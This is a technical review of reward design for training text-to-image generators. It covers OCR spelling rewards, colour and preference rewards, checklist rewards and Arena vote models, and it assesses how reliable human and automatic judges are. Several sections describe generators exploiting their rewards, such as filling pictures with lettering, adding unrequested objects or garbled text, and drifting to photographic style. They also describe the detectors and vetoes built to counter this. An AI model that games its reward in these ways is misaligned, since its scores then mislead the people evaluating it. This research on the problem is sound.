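GPT-4o wrote about 20,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts, each asking for a sign with particular words. Training raised the text accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 59% to 92%. This accuracy is the average reward, not the share of signs with fully correct text. On a 15-character sign, a reward of 0.92 corresponds to slightly more than one mistake.

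The KL penalty again preserved image quality with little loss of accuracy. Training without it reached 93% accuracy but lowered the DeQA score for image quality from 4.07 to 3.66, while training with it kept the score at 4.06.

Zhang and Liu tested the released model on 200 of the test prompts, with 32 images per prompt, to find out how many signs were entirely right. They counted an image as correct only if it earned the full reward under the released code. The average reward rose from 0.54 to 0.92, but only 64% of the images were correct, up from 19%.

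| Characters, without spaces | Base model, one image | Trained model, one image | Base model, 32 images | Trained model, 32 images | Strings the base model never spelled | Of these, spelled at least once after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 13 | 28% | 73% | 85% | 96% | 12 | 9 |
| 14–16 | 16% | 65% | 79% | 100% | 12 | 12 |
| 17 or more | 10% | 51% | 71% | 97% | 18 | 16 |
| All | 19% | 64% | 79% | 97% | 42 | 37 |

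Most of the improvement is in reliability, with 84% of the gain coming from strings that the base model had already spelled correctly at least once. It takes 12 images from the base model to match one from the trained model. But the trained model also spelled 37 of the 42 strings that the base model had never spelled correctly. "Unlock Secrets", for example, went from 0 correct images out of 32 to 28. The average success rate on the 42 strings was still only 35%.

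Both models failed on five of the strings, including "subsequently" and "E=mc²". The OCR software may have caused some of these failures by misreading correct text. The test may also have passed some incorrect images, since it accepts wrong capitals and extra text around the requested words.

### Text that fills the picture

The reward scores only the text, not the rest of the scene. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the text task without a KL penalty. From around the middle of training, image quality fell quickly and lettering covered more and more of the picture, until the model produced correct words and almost no scene.

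After 480 training steps, text accuracy rose from 58% to 94%, but GenEval accuracy fell from 63% to 52% and the average of three preference scores fell by 12%. Larger letters are probably easier for OCR software to read, and the released code does not penalise repeated words. Either could lead the model to add more lettering, but the study does not test either explanation.

Wang and colleagues blame GRPO's clipping rule, which limits the ratio between a denoising step's new and old probabilities. In a flow-matching model, the logarithm of this ratio has a negative average:

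average log ratio = −(shift)² / (2σ²h)

The shift is how far the update has moved the centre of the predicted next picture, σ is the noise level and h is the step size. Because ratios tend to fall below 1, those for images with positive advantages rarely reach the upper limit, so training keeps pushing the model towards these images. GRPO-Guard removes this bias and evens out update sizes across denoising steps.

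With these changes, text accuracy reached 93%, GenEval accuracy was 65%, and the preference scores fell by only 1%. People who compared 100 pairs of images also preferred the new method's image quality. Both versions left out the KL penalty, so this comparison does not show whether the correction works better than the penalty Liu and colleagues used.

### Rewarding text and colour together

An ordinary OCR reward also doesn't measure the letters' colour or position in the image. In *Multi-GRPO*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025) added colour to the task by making each of Flow-GRPO's text prompts specify one of ten colours for the lettering. The resulting dataset, OCR-Color-10, has 17,641 training prompts and 914 test prompts.

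Each image receives three rewards. OCR software checks the spelling, and PickScore measures general preference. A vision-language model checks the colour by answering a question such as "purple text?", and the reward is the probability it gives to "yes".

Simply adding the rewards can let one of them dominate. Suppose the spelling rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the PickScore rewards have one of 0.01. An image that is one standard deviation above average in spelling gains 0.2, while one that is equally far above average in PickScore gains only 0.01. Lyu and colleagues therefore standardise each reward separately and then average the results:

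advantage = (spelling advantage + colour advantage + PickScore advantage) / 3

They also branch each image into several versions early in denoising, so they can judge an early step by the average reward of all the images produced from it. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

| Training | Colour reward | Spelling reward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.814 | 0.654 | 22.24 |
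| Flow-GRPO with the rewards added together | 0.947 | 0.943 | 22.59 |
| Multi-GRPO | 0.952 | 0.938 | 23.31 |
| Multi-GRPO without dividing by three | 0.984 | 0.955 | 23.78 |

Simply adding the rewards together was enough to teach both spelling and colour. Standardising each reward separately mainly helped PickScore, which had barely improved under simple addition. That gain matters because training on spelling alone made PickScore fall rapidly. Leaving out the division by three improved all three scores, so the results depend on the size of the updates as well as the balance between rewards. The same three programs supplied the rewards and graded the results, and no people rated the images.

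### Malformed letters that software still reads

OCR software can return the right word for a sign with a missing stroke. Zhu and colleagues explain that the software uses learned language patterns to fill in damaged letters, and that it may skip blurred or badly distorted text altogether. In either case, the reward can be higher than the image deserves.

To measure this weakness, they had annotators mark malformed characters in generated images and tested whether programs could count them roughly correctly. On English text, three specialist OCR programs scored zero, which is unsurprising because their normal output can't mark a letter as malformed. General vision-language models did little better. GPT-5 scored 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms.

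Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned a vision-language model to transcribe text and flag malformed characters. Its training data combined the annotators' labels with synthetic Chinese characters in which a program had deleted, swapped or inserted strokes. The new model scored 0.86 on the English test. It supplies a reward with two equally weighted parts, and the first is for the shape of the characters:

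shape score = 1 − 5 × (malformed characters / all characters), with a minimum of 0

One malformed character in ten lowers this score to 0.5, and two lower it to zero. Without the factor of five, a single bad letter would have little effect on the score. The second part matches the words in the image to the requested words and penalises any left over. A sign that reads "OPEN LATE OPEN LATE" gets 0.5 for this part, whereas Flow-GRPO's released code would give it full marks.

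The table compares this reward with an ordinary OCR reward on prompts that Zhu and colleagues assembled from several benchmarks. Text match runs from 0 to 1.

| Generator and language | Text match: before | OCR reward | New reward | Well-formed characters: before | OCR reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, English | 0.265 | 0.462 | 0.506 | 67.1% | 94.0% | 95.9% |
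| FLUX.1 [dev], English | 0.336 | 0.602 | 0.719 | 67.2% | 97.6% | 98.8% |
| Qwen-Image, English | 0.729 | 0.827 | 0.837 | 96.4% | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| Qwen-Image, Chinese | 0.810 | 0.874 | 0.897 | 93.3% | 95.3% | 97.3% |

For the two weaker generators, the ordinary OCR reward produced most of the improvement in letter shapes, probably because badly malformed letters cause enough misreadings for this reward to penalise them. The new reward made more difference for Qwen-Image in Chinese, where the remaining faults are rarer and perhaps subtler. The OCR reward cut that model's share of malformed Chinese characters from 6.7% to 4.7%, and the new reward cut it to 2.7%.

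The model that produced these scores also supplied the new reward, so the scores may favour that reward. On the original benchmarks' own scores, the new reward's advantage over the OCR reward was less consistent. FLUX improved from 0.754 to 0.845 on one benchmark but stayed level on another, at 0.778 and 0.777.

Later work on Chinese also suggests that the shape of characters needs its own reward. *TextVerifier* (2026) reports that a reward for recognition alone raised Qwen-Image's share of correct characters only from 81.2% to 82.2%, while adding a check on their shape raised it to 91.5%. Here too, the same program supplied the reward and judged the result. An ordinary OCR program treats each character as one unit, so a reward based on it may be the same for very different errors within a character. *Decompose Radicals, Then Reward* (2026) instead compares the components of each character,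 which gives the generator credit for the parts it gets right.

Other rewards are meant to measure more of what a reader would notice. *TextAlign* (2026) calls a vision-language model three separate times to judge whether the image has readable text at all, whether the words are right and whether the individual characters are well formed. The combined score can be used with either GRPO or DPO. *VAR RL Done Right* (2026) still uses ordinary OCR software, but its reward includes the software's confidence in each word as well as spelling similarity and a penalty term.

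### Preference pairs for parts of a sign

Shuai and colleagues avoided automatic rewards by asking people to mark the correct and incorrect areas of text in 7,117 generated images. Whole-image DPO discards much of this information. For example, if a prompt asks for "12345", an image that gets only "123" right is preferred to one that gets only "45" right, so DPO trains the model away from the second image, including its correct "45".

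Their version of DPO compares areas of images rather than whole images. Where one image has a character right and another has it wrong, training favours the correct version of that area. It also favours the correct areas of an image over the incorrect areas of the same image. The comparison between images gets 70% of the weight.

The model is a version of FLUX.1 [dev] that takes a picture of the requested characters as input. Shuai and colleagues first fine-tuned it on images containing text, then tried several ways of using the human labels. A vision-language model read the text in the generated images, and the table shows how often all of it was correct.

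| Training | Several languages | Complex characters |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 80.2% | 69.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the labelled images | 82.4% | 74.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the correct areas only | 82.8% | 75.5% |
| DPO on areas | 87.7% | 80.2% |
| DPO on areas, with extra guidance | 89.3% | 83.5% |

The results on complex characters separate the effect of preference training from that of extra data more clearly than most. More training on the same images added 4.3 percentage points, restricting that training to the correct areas added another 1.4, and learning from the incorrect areas as well added a further 4.7. The extra guidance is applied only during image generation, where it amplifies the difference between the first-stage model and the final one inside the text areas.

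A vision-language model can overlook malformed strokes, so the human ratings are important. On a scale of 1 to 10, people rated character accuracy at 7.53 after the first stage and 8.31 for the full method. Their ratings of the images' appearance hardly changed, going from 7.95 to 7.91.

### Text training in released models

Several released generators were also trained with text rewards. Zhu and colleagues list Seedream 3.0, Qwen-Image, X-Omni and BLIP3o-NEXT among the models that use reinforcement learning to improve text. *TextRefine* (2026) adds that X-Omni's rewards use OCR on long passages. A finished model's score cannot show how much this training contributed, because it also depends on the model's architecture and training images.

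Training a released model further gives a cleaner comparison because the architecture stays the same. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen-Image with the OCR reward, its text match in English rose from 0.729 to 0.827. But the differences between generators are at least as large. Even after training with the new reward, FLUX.1 [dev] reached 0.719, slightly below Qwen-Image before any extra training. Qwen-Image's lead could come from its data, its architecture or its developers' own reinforcement learning, and these scores don't show how much each contributed.

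The form of the input can matter more than the reward, especially in less common scripts. EasyText, which has no reinforcement learning stage, builds on FLUX.1 [dev] and receives a picture of the requested letters. Shuai and colleagues compared it with two models that receive only a written prompt:

| Language | EasyText | Qwen-Image | X-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92% | 87% | 51% |
| Korean | 77% | 21% | 2% |
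| Thai | 81% | 5% | 0% |

The percentages are again the share of texts that were entirely correct. This task is easier because the model is given a picture of the letters, so it does not need to know how to write a script it has rarely seen. The comparison has no version of X-Omni trained without its text reward, so X-Omni's low scores do not show that the reward failed.

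## Long, open-ended prompts: combining votes with checklists

Text-recognition software can check the wording on a sign, but users often ask for images with many other requirements. On Arena, the public site where users compare models, one user requested a colouring-book page with a half-inch margin and a symmetrical mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. No simple program can check all of this, and a person who votes for the prettier of two pages may not notice that a cassette is missing.

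Ban and colleagues, who work at the company that runs Arena and at the University of California, Los Angeles, trained generators on such prompts with two kinds of reward. One comes from a network that predicts users' votes, and the other from checklists of yes-or-no questions written for each prompt. They applied the method to FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4, two recent generators with public weights.

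Training used 10,000 prompts from Arena's users. A language model had first removed requests to edit an existing picture, very short prompts, prompts in other languages and prompts that relied on obscure names. This filtering seems to have helped, since a model trained on 100,000 unfiltered prompts did 3.6 percentage points worse.

### The votes and the first checklist

The preference reward is a Bradley–Terry model, like ImageReward and PickScore, but it was trained on far more data, about 5 million votes cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. Most of the benefit came from the first 100,000 votes. A generator fine-tuned with a reward model trained on 10,000 votes beat the base model in 53.7% of comparisons. This rose to 60.7% with 100,000 votes, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. Ban and colleagues also repeated their main experiments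 with PickScore instead of their own model.

The first checklist covers faithfulness. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 182,230 questions for the 10,000 prompts, an average of about 18 per prompt and a maximum of 70. Each question checks one detail, and some questions depend on others. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced such dependencies because question-answering models contradict themselves. For example, a model may answer that a picture contains no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle is blue.

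The table uses the example prompt from the instructions to Gemini, "A red cat sitting on a blue chair". The answers are for an invented image of a red cat on a blue rug.

| Question | Depends on | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a cat? | – | Yes |
| 2. Is the cat red? | 1 | Yes |
| 3. Is there a chair? | – | No |
| 4. Is the chair blue? | 3 | No (automatic) |
| 5. Is the cat sitting on the chair? | 1 and 3 | No (automatic) |

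The reward is the share of "yes" answers, here 2/5 = 0.4. Because questions 4 and 5 depend on question 3, the program enters "no" for both when the answer to question 3 is "no". If the judge had to answer question 4 instead, it might accept the blue rug and raise the reward to 0.6. During training, the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B answers the remaining questions for every image.

This checklist comes from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which used GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a checklist and PickScore together. The study then changed one part of the checklist at a time and compared the results with the full method. A model trained without the dependencies won 45.8% of comparisons. Replacing the questions for each prompt with 15 general ones, such as whether the key objects are present, lowered the win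 rate by 3.4 percentage points.

### A second checklist for unwanted additions

A faithfulness checklist does not penalise extra objects, so a generator can exploit it by making every requested item unmistakable. One user wanted children's toys to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. After training on votes and the faithfulness checklist, FLUX.2 also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

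Ban and colleagues therefore added a second checklist, with 26,213 questions about things that should be absent. In one prompt, the user requests a round, ultra-modern logo with no background for a channel called MaurzTV. The second checklist for this prompt includes questions about whether the background is completely plain, whether the picture keeps to a logo style without looking photographic, and whether it is free of prominent objects the user did not request. "Yes" always means the image complies, and the reward is again the share of "yes" answers.

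Such questions suit a logo but not a prompt like "cat in red moccasins", which leaves the setting to the generator. A language model therefore labelled 3,140 prompts as strict, 4,443 as neutral and 2,405 as open. A gate, g, controls whether the second checklist counts:

g = 1 for a strict prompt, and g = 0 for any other prompt

To check the labels, two of the researchers classified 400 prompts themselves. For 89.5% of the prompts, they agreed with the language model on whether the prompt was strict.

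When the second checklist applied to every prompt, the generator removed harmless detail as well as clutter, and in one example it reduced the background to flat white. Adding the gate raised the win rate against the base model from 60.5% to 64.2% with the Arena reward model, and from 52.0% to 58.1% with PickScore.

### Putting the rewards on one scale

Because the three rewards have different ranges, Ban and colleagues first standardise each one separately, as Lyu and colleagues did for spelling and colour:

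z = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation cover all 1,152 images in a training step, 24 for each of 48 prompts. The combined reward is then a plain sum with equal weights:

R = z(preference) + z(faithfulness) + g × z(additions)

Suppose an image is attractive and fairly accurate but cluttered, so it scores 1.5 for preference, 0.5 for faithfulness and −1.0 on the second checklist. R is 2.0 if the prompt is open and 1.0 if it is strict, because the second checklist counts only for strict prompts.

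The method adapts a technique from language models. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) noticed that GRPO loses information when it adds up several rewards before standardising them. For example, suppose two answers to one question are graded on two pass-or-fail tests. The first answer fails both, and the second passes one or both. Either way, GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, so passing two tests gives no more advantage than passing one. Standardising the test rewards separately before adding them gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the second answer passes both.

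This argument applies only partly to the Arena recipe, because Ban and colleagues divide by the spread of the whole batch, whereas Liu, Dong and colleagues standardise within the group of answers to one question. When all answers share a divisor, passing two tests would count for more than passing one even if the rewards were added first. The remaining benefit of standardising the rewards before adding them is that each has a comparable influence.

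Ban, Xie and colleagues compared separate standardisation with plain addition on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a comparison the Arena study does not make. Separate standardisation won 51.3% of comparisons overall, but plain addition won 57.2% on faithfulness alone. The faithfulness figure is rough, because it comes from a keyword search of the judge's written reasons that found no clear verdict in 30–40% of them. Still, it suggests that separate standardisation may make the images look better but less accurate.

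### Learning from good and bad images

Training uses the combined reward in the update rule from *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Unlike Flow-GRPO, this rule needs only the finished images and their rewards, so any sampler can produce the images.

The training program first compares each image's R with the average for the same prompt and converts the difference to a weight, w, between 0 and 1:

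A = (R − mean R for the prompt) / standard deviation of R in the batch

w = 0.5 + 0.5 × (A / 5), with A / 5 held between −1 and 1

An average image gets a weight of 0.5. If A is 1, the weight is 0.6, and if A is −2, it is 0.3.

The program then mixes the image with fresh noise, as in pretraining, and calculates the true direction from image to noise, v. With the setting that Ban and colleagues used, the loss is:

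loss = w × ‖v_new − v‖² + (1 − w) × ‖(2 × v_old − v_new) − v‖²

Here v_new is the prediction of the model being trained, and v_old is the prediction of the copy that made the image. The first term pulls v_new towards the image. The second term pulls the reflection of v_new through v_old towards v, which pushes v_new away from v.

For a single image, setting the slope of the loss to zero gives the best prediction:

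v_new = v_old + (2w − 1) × (v − v_old)

A weight of 0.6 moves the prediction a fifth of the way towards the image, a weight of 0.5 leaves it unchanged, and a weight of 0.3 moves it away by two-fifths of the distance. Reward-weighted training has only the attracting term. When Zheng and colleagues removed the repelling term from their method, rewards collapsed almost immediately.

With their method, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 98% on GenEval within about 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 95%. Zheng and colleagues switched off guidance, so their model started from 24% instead of 63%. They update the copy of the model that makes the images gradually, because when they replaced it after every step, training progressed quickly at first and then collapsed. *CheckDistill* (2026) uses the same update for image editing, with a checklist for each instruction.

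### Two exploits and a veto

After the first round of training, Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of their best FLUX.2 model and found two recurring exploits. The model sometimes added unrequested, garbled text, such as meaningless letters on a napkin. It also drifted towards photographs when the prompt named another style. When a prompt asked for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow, the base model kept the style, but the trained model produced a realistic scene.

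They built a detector for each exploit, using the same vision-language model as judge. The text detector checks every image for gibberish or accidental repetition. The style detector runs only when the prompt specifies a non-photographic style. It compares the new image with one the base model made for the same prompt, because a single image may not show whether the model has drifted.

If either detector finds a fault, the program cancels any positive preference reward:

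new preference score = z(preference) − veto × max(z(preference), 0), where veto is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise

The cluttered image from the earlier example had a preference score of 1.5. If it also contained gibberish, that score would fall to 0, and R for a strict prompt would fall from 1.0 to −0.5. A negative preference score would stay the same.

Under this rule, an image gets no reward for passing the detectors. When Ban and colleagues instead added a reward for passing, the win rate with the Arena reward model was only 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto. With PickScore, it was 41.9%, compared with 57.1%. They argue that a positive reward gives the generator another target to exploit. Using the detectors without checking whether each fault mattered for the prompt lowered the win rate to 55.9% with the Arena reward model but made almost no difference with PickScore.

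The veto did not improve on the first-round model's overall win rate of 64.2%, but it changed the reasons for winning. Faithfulness accounted for 16% of the new model's wins, up from 9%, and clean text for 9%, up from 3%. Composition accounted for a larger share of the first model's wins than of the new model's.

### Averaging two adapters

Because the two models had different strengths, Ban and colleagues averaged them. Both consist of the same frozen base model and a LoRA adapter, so the average needs no further training:

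final change to the weights = ½ × change from the first adapter + ½ × change from the second

The first model clearly lost to the base model on 204 of 1,000 test prompts and the second on 234, but both clearly lost on only 92. The average won 56.0% of comparisons on prompts that only the first model had lost, and 39.7% on those that only the second had lost.

As a control, the researchers averaged two versions of the second model saved at different points in training. With the Arena reward model, this average reached 64.4%, compared with 66.0% for the average of the two different models. The gap was wider with PickScore, at 56.1% compared with 62.6%.

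The PickScore comparison is also cleaner because the researchers used the same averaging method in both cases, so the method cannot explain the gap. They averaged each of the two thin tables in the LoRA adapters separately, which is simpler but not quite the same as averaging the tables' products. For the Arena reward model, they computed the exact average of the products only when they combined the two different models.

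### Comparisons with the base model

In the main test, Gemini 3.5 Flash compared images from each trained model with images from the base model on 1,000 Arena prompts. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a split decision counted as half a win. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, then judged the same images. The table shows how often each version of FLUX.2 won.

| Rewards used in training | Gemini judge, Arena reward model | Gemini judge, PickScore | GPT-5.4 judge, Arena reward model | GPT-5.4 judge, PickScore |
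|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| Faithfulness checklist only | 36.6% | 36.6% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Both | 58.9% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| Both, with the gated second checklist | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 61.1% |
| The same, with the veto | 63.5% | 57.1% | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| Average of the last two models | 66.0% | 62.6% | 57.2% | 62.3% |

Neither reward worked well alone. The models trained on preference added generic decoration and left out requested content. When Gemini judged only faithfulness, these models fell below 50% and kept getting worse, even though images from the one trained on Arena votes still looked at least as good as the base model's.

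Training on the faithfulness checklist alone made images less detailed. In the published examples, the images also lost requested styles and scenery, although the checklist is supposed to cover style. A plain picture may be an easier way for a generator to satisfy many small questions, but the study does not test this.

Both judges preferred the two rewards together to either one alone, whichever preference model supplied the votes. They disagree about how much the gated second checklist helps. With the Arena reward model, it added 5.3 points according to Gemini and only 0.4 according to GPT-5.4. With PickScore, it added 0.4 points according to Gemini and 7.4 according to GPT-5.4. The paper's text gives the gains under Gemini as 7.1 and 4.9 points, which does not match its table.

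A mixture of older rewards did much worse. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2 with the multi-reward recipe published with DiffusionNFT, which combines PickScore, a Human Preference Score and the CLIP score, with added stages for GenEval and text recognition. The resulting model won only 29.0% of comparisons with Gemini as the judge and 39.6% with GPT-5.4. Rewards that lead to high scores on short test prompts can evidently make a strong generator worse on the prompts people actually write.

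The figures for the best models are probably somewhat high, because the researchers chose the best of five saved versions from each run using Gemini's verdicts on the same 1,000 prompts that appear in the table. They also tested the chosen versions on 791 prompts from another benchmark, where the final model won 60.1%, compared with 66.0% on the Arena prompts. Ban and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to simpler prompts, but the selection method could also have contributed. On these prompts, the second checklist added less than a point and averaging the adapters added almost four.

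Ideogram 4 needed one more reward because training damaged its ability to write text. The added reward gives half its weight to an exact match with the requested words and the rest to near matches and recovered words. With the Arena reward model, Gemini preferred the model trained on votes and faithfulness in 40.1% of comparisons with the base model, while GPT-5.4 preferred it in 57.9%. Adding the gated second checklist raised these rates to 55.3% for Gemini and 62.3% for GPT-5.4.

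A smaller training set may be enough. With PickScore as the preference reward, the averaged FLUX.2 model won 61.5% of comparisons judged by Gemini when trained on 1,000 prompts, and 62.6% when trained on the full 10,000.

### Votes on the live leaderboard

The strongest evidence comes from the Arena site, where users compared Ban and colleagues' models with other generators without knowing which was which. FLUX.2's score rose from 1,133 to 1,190 after the first round of training and to 1,202 for the averaged model. On the usual Elo scale, that 69-point gain means the averaged model would win about 60% of direct comparisons with the original.

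The improvement is much larger than the margins of error, which are 14 points for the base model and 13 for the averaged one, but the final step from 1,190 to 1,202 is not. Ideogram 4 rose from 1,204 to 1,224, with margins of 4 and 13 points. This put it above every other open model on the leaderboard, but a 20-point difference corresponds to winning only about 53% of the time.

These votes measure overall preference, not correctness. The Arena reward model learned from votes on the same site, so training pushed the generator toward the tastes of the people who later judged its images. The automatic judges compare images on faithfulness to the prompt, spelling and quality, but the main test records only which image they chose overall.

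No annotator checked the 182,230 faithfulness questions. If Gemini misread a prompt, training would reward the wrong image, and if it left out a detail, training would ignore that detail. Each recipe also had only one training run. The published error margins for the judges' verdicts, about 2.5 points either way, account for the choice of prompts but not for random variation between training runs, so small differences between recipes could disappear in a second run. The much larger gap between single and combined rewards is more likely to hold up, especially since it appeared with both preference models and both judges.

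### Counting the requirements that an image meets

Ban, Xie and colleagues test correctness more directly, though on older generators. Their benchmark contains 310 prompts from Arena's users, chosen for their length and difficulty. On average, a prompt is about 430 words long and comes with 30 yes-or-no questions. A generator's score is the share of questions answered "yes".

The best of 11 commercial systems, a version of Gemini 3 Pro's image generator, scored only 85.5%, and the lowest scored 52.3%. Popularity was a poor guide to faithfulness. Recraft V4 ranked 29th on the public leaderboard but fourth of the 11 on the checklists, while HunyuanImage 3.0 ranked 15th on the leaderboard but tenth on the checklists.

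The researchers also scored the two open generators that they had trained:

| Rewards used in training | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1 [dev] |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 32.8% | 44.6% |
| PickScore | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| HPSv3 | 28.1% | 46.8% |
| PickScore and faithfulness checklist | 40.5% | 52.9% |

The combined reward raised both scores by about 8 percentage points, several times the gain from PickScore alone. One vision-language model judged the training images and a different one graded the benchmark, which makes it less likely that the generators had only learned the first model's quirks. However, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions for both training and testing, so both sets of questions may miss the same things.

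People also preferred the combined model to base Stable Diffusion in 55.9% of 760 votes, though they too were choosing the better image overall. On the hardest prompts, the trained Stable Diffusion model still missed about three-fifths of the requirements, and the trained FLUX.1 model missed almost half.

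## How far raters and automatic metrics can be trusted

How much training appears to improve images depends on who or what judges them. People and automatic metrics both make mistakes, and the way researchers collect and count judgments can change the result for the same images. Human ratings matter most, because researchers also use them to check the automatic metrics.

### The question, the scale and the vote

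Raters need separate questions for faithfulness and fidelity. *ImagenHub* (2023) has them score each one as 0, 0.5 or 1. In one of its examples, the requested words on a sign are misspelled but the image looks real, so it gets 0.5 for faithfulness and 1 for fidelity. A single overall score would hide the spelling mistake. The half mark makes averages ambiguous, since an average faithfulness score of 0.5 could mean that every image scored 0.5 or that half scored 1 and the rest scored 0.

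In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked raters whether each image matched its prompt and whether its objects were well formed. They needed only the first answer, but added the second question to help raters judge the match separately from image quality.

When raters compare two models directly, each model's win rate depends on how many votes a win requires. The 2023 study of counts and colours counted a win only if at least seven of nine raters agreed. Suppose each rater independently has a 60% chance of preferring model A to model B. With a simple majority of nine, A wins 73% of comparisons and B wins 27%. With the same preferences but a seven-vote threshold, A wins 23%, B wins about 2%, and the rest have no winner.

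Ties cause similar confusion. If A wins 40 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 30, its win rate is 40% of all comparisons, 57% without the ties, or 55% if each tie counts as half a win.

Adding raters makes the majority vote more accurate, but by less than it would if their mistakes were independent, because several raters often misjudge the same ambiguous image. If mistakes were independent and each rater were right 90% of the time, a majority of three would be right 97% of the time and a majority of five 99%.

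The measured success rate also depends on how many attempts each prompt gets. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (2025), five graduate students checked images for the exact number of objects, and a prompt counted as solved if at least one of its four images was right. If each image independently has a 30% chance of being right, this rule gives a success rate of 76%.

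Results about raters and metrics from one experimental set-up may not hold in another. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko*, examined how the choice of prompts, human annotations and evaluation task affects such results, and they warn against relying on a single subset of the data.

### How closely people agree

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report unusually detailed figures on agreement in *UniGenBench++*. Their benchmark has 600 prompts, each with a checklist of requirements and written in short and long versions in both English and Chinese. To check the automatic judge, they drew 1,200 items from the output of ten generators. Each item was a prompt, an image and one requirement, such as a colour or an action. Five people independently judged whether the image met the requirement, without knowing which generator had made it.

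On average, two raters gave the same answer 91% of the time. When Wang and colleagues compared each rater with the majority of the other four, the rater matched it 94.8% of the time, excluding the 3% of judgments on which the other four were evenly split.

High percentages are easy to reach on this test because most of the images were right. The scores for the ten generators imply that the majority answered "yes" for 992 of the 1,200 items, so a rater who always answered "yes" would match it 83% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

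kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa compares two judges' agreement with chance agreement, which is how often they would agree if each kept their own overall share of "yes" answers but gave them at random. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.78 when one rater was compared with the other four. Fleiss' kappa, a version for several raters, was 0.74 across all five.

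Two raters agreed 94% of the time on style and 93% on attributes such as colour and number, but only 86% on requirements that involve logical reasoning. We can hardly expect an automatic metric to match people on requirements that people judge differently.

### Similarity scores

Researchers usually validate the CLIP score and similar measures by checking whether people chose the higher-scoring image. In the 2023 study, which used short prompts, the CLIP score did worse on this check than a reward model trained on human labels. Recent validation studies focus on other judges, and neither Kamath and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues include the CLIP score in their main comparisons with people. It is therefore less clear how well the score agrees with people on images from current generators.

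Similarity scores may be more useful for a narrow question, such as whether one object has a particular attribute. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a system that checks generated images and edits or regenerates those that fail. To check an attribute, the system crops the image around one object and compares the crop with a short phrase that names the object and the attribute. Cropping makes other objects less likely to influence the score.

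### Object detectors and the ageing of GenEval

When Ghosh and colleagues released GenEval in 2023, its detector-based program matched human judgments on 83% of images. According to Kamath and colleagues, it matched them on 91% of the images where all the raters agreed. Kamath and colleagues later tested whether these rates held for newer generators. They collected 23,226 judgments of images from eight generators, with three people judging each image. All three gave the same answer for 85% of the images.

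GenEval 2 is a harder benchmark than GenEval, with 800 prompts. Each prompt combines 3 to 10 elements, such as objects, attributes, relations and numbers from two to seven. For example, "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven elements. The table compares automatic scores with human judgments on both benchmarks and lists the generators in rough order of release. For GenEval 2, the human score is the share of images with every element right.

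| Generator | GenEval: program | GenEval: people | GenEval 2: program | GenEval 2: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 21.3 | 14.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 22.8 | 14.3 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 62.9 | 73.1 | 21.1 | 15.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 23.1 | 16.0 |
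| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 33.8 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 44.6 | 31.0 |

GenEval's score was within about 3 points of the human score for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. This error changes the order of the models, since GenEval ranks Gemini below Bagel and Qwen-Image, while people rank it first.

Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. The detector learned from everyday photographs, which usually show dining tables from above with chairs or people around them, so it can fail to recognise a table that a newer generator draws differently. Its position rule can also wrongly fail an image of a suitcase under a table because the boxes around the two objects overlap.

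GenEval has also become too easy. FLUX.1 [dev], Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image all scored at least 94.8% with human raters when a language model first added detail to the prompts. On GenEval 2, the best score with human raters was 35.8%, by Qwen-Image, also with the more detailed prompts.

The drift makes comparisons between trained and untrained models uncertain. Flow-GRPO reaches 95% on GenEval and GPT-4o 84%, but GenEval may score GPT-4o's images too low, as it does those of other recent generators. Flow-GRPO trains on the detector, which pushes a model towards images that the detector recognises. The rise from 63% to 95% within one model is safer evidence than the gap between the two models.

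A later audit found more wrongly rejected images. Mun and colleagues took the 227 images from their system that had failed GenEval and asked GPT-5.5 whether each met the requirements.

| Skill | Failed GenEval | Accepted by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Colours matched to objects | 90 | 75 |
| Colour | 41 | 29 |
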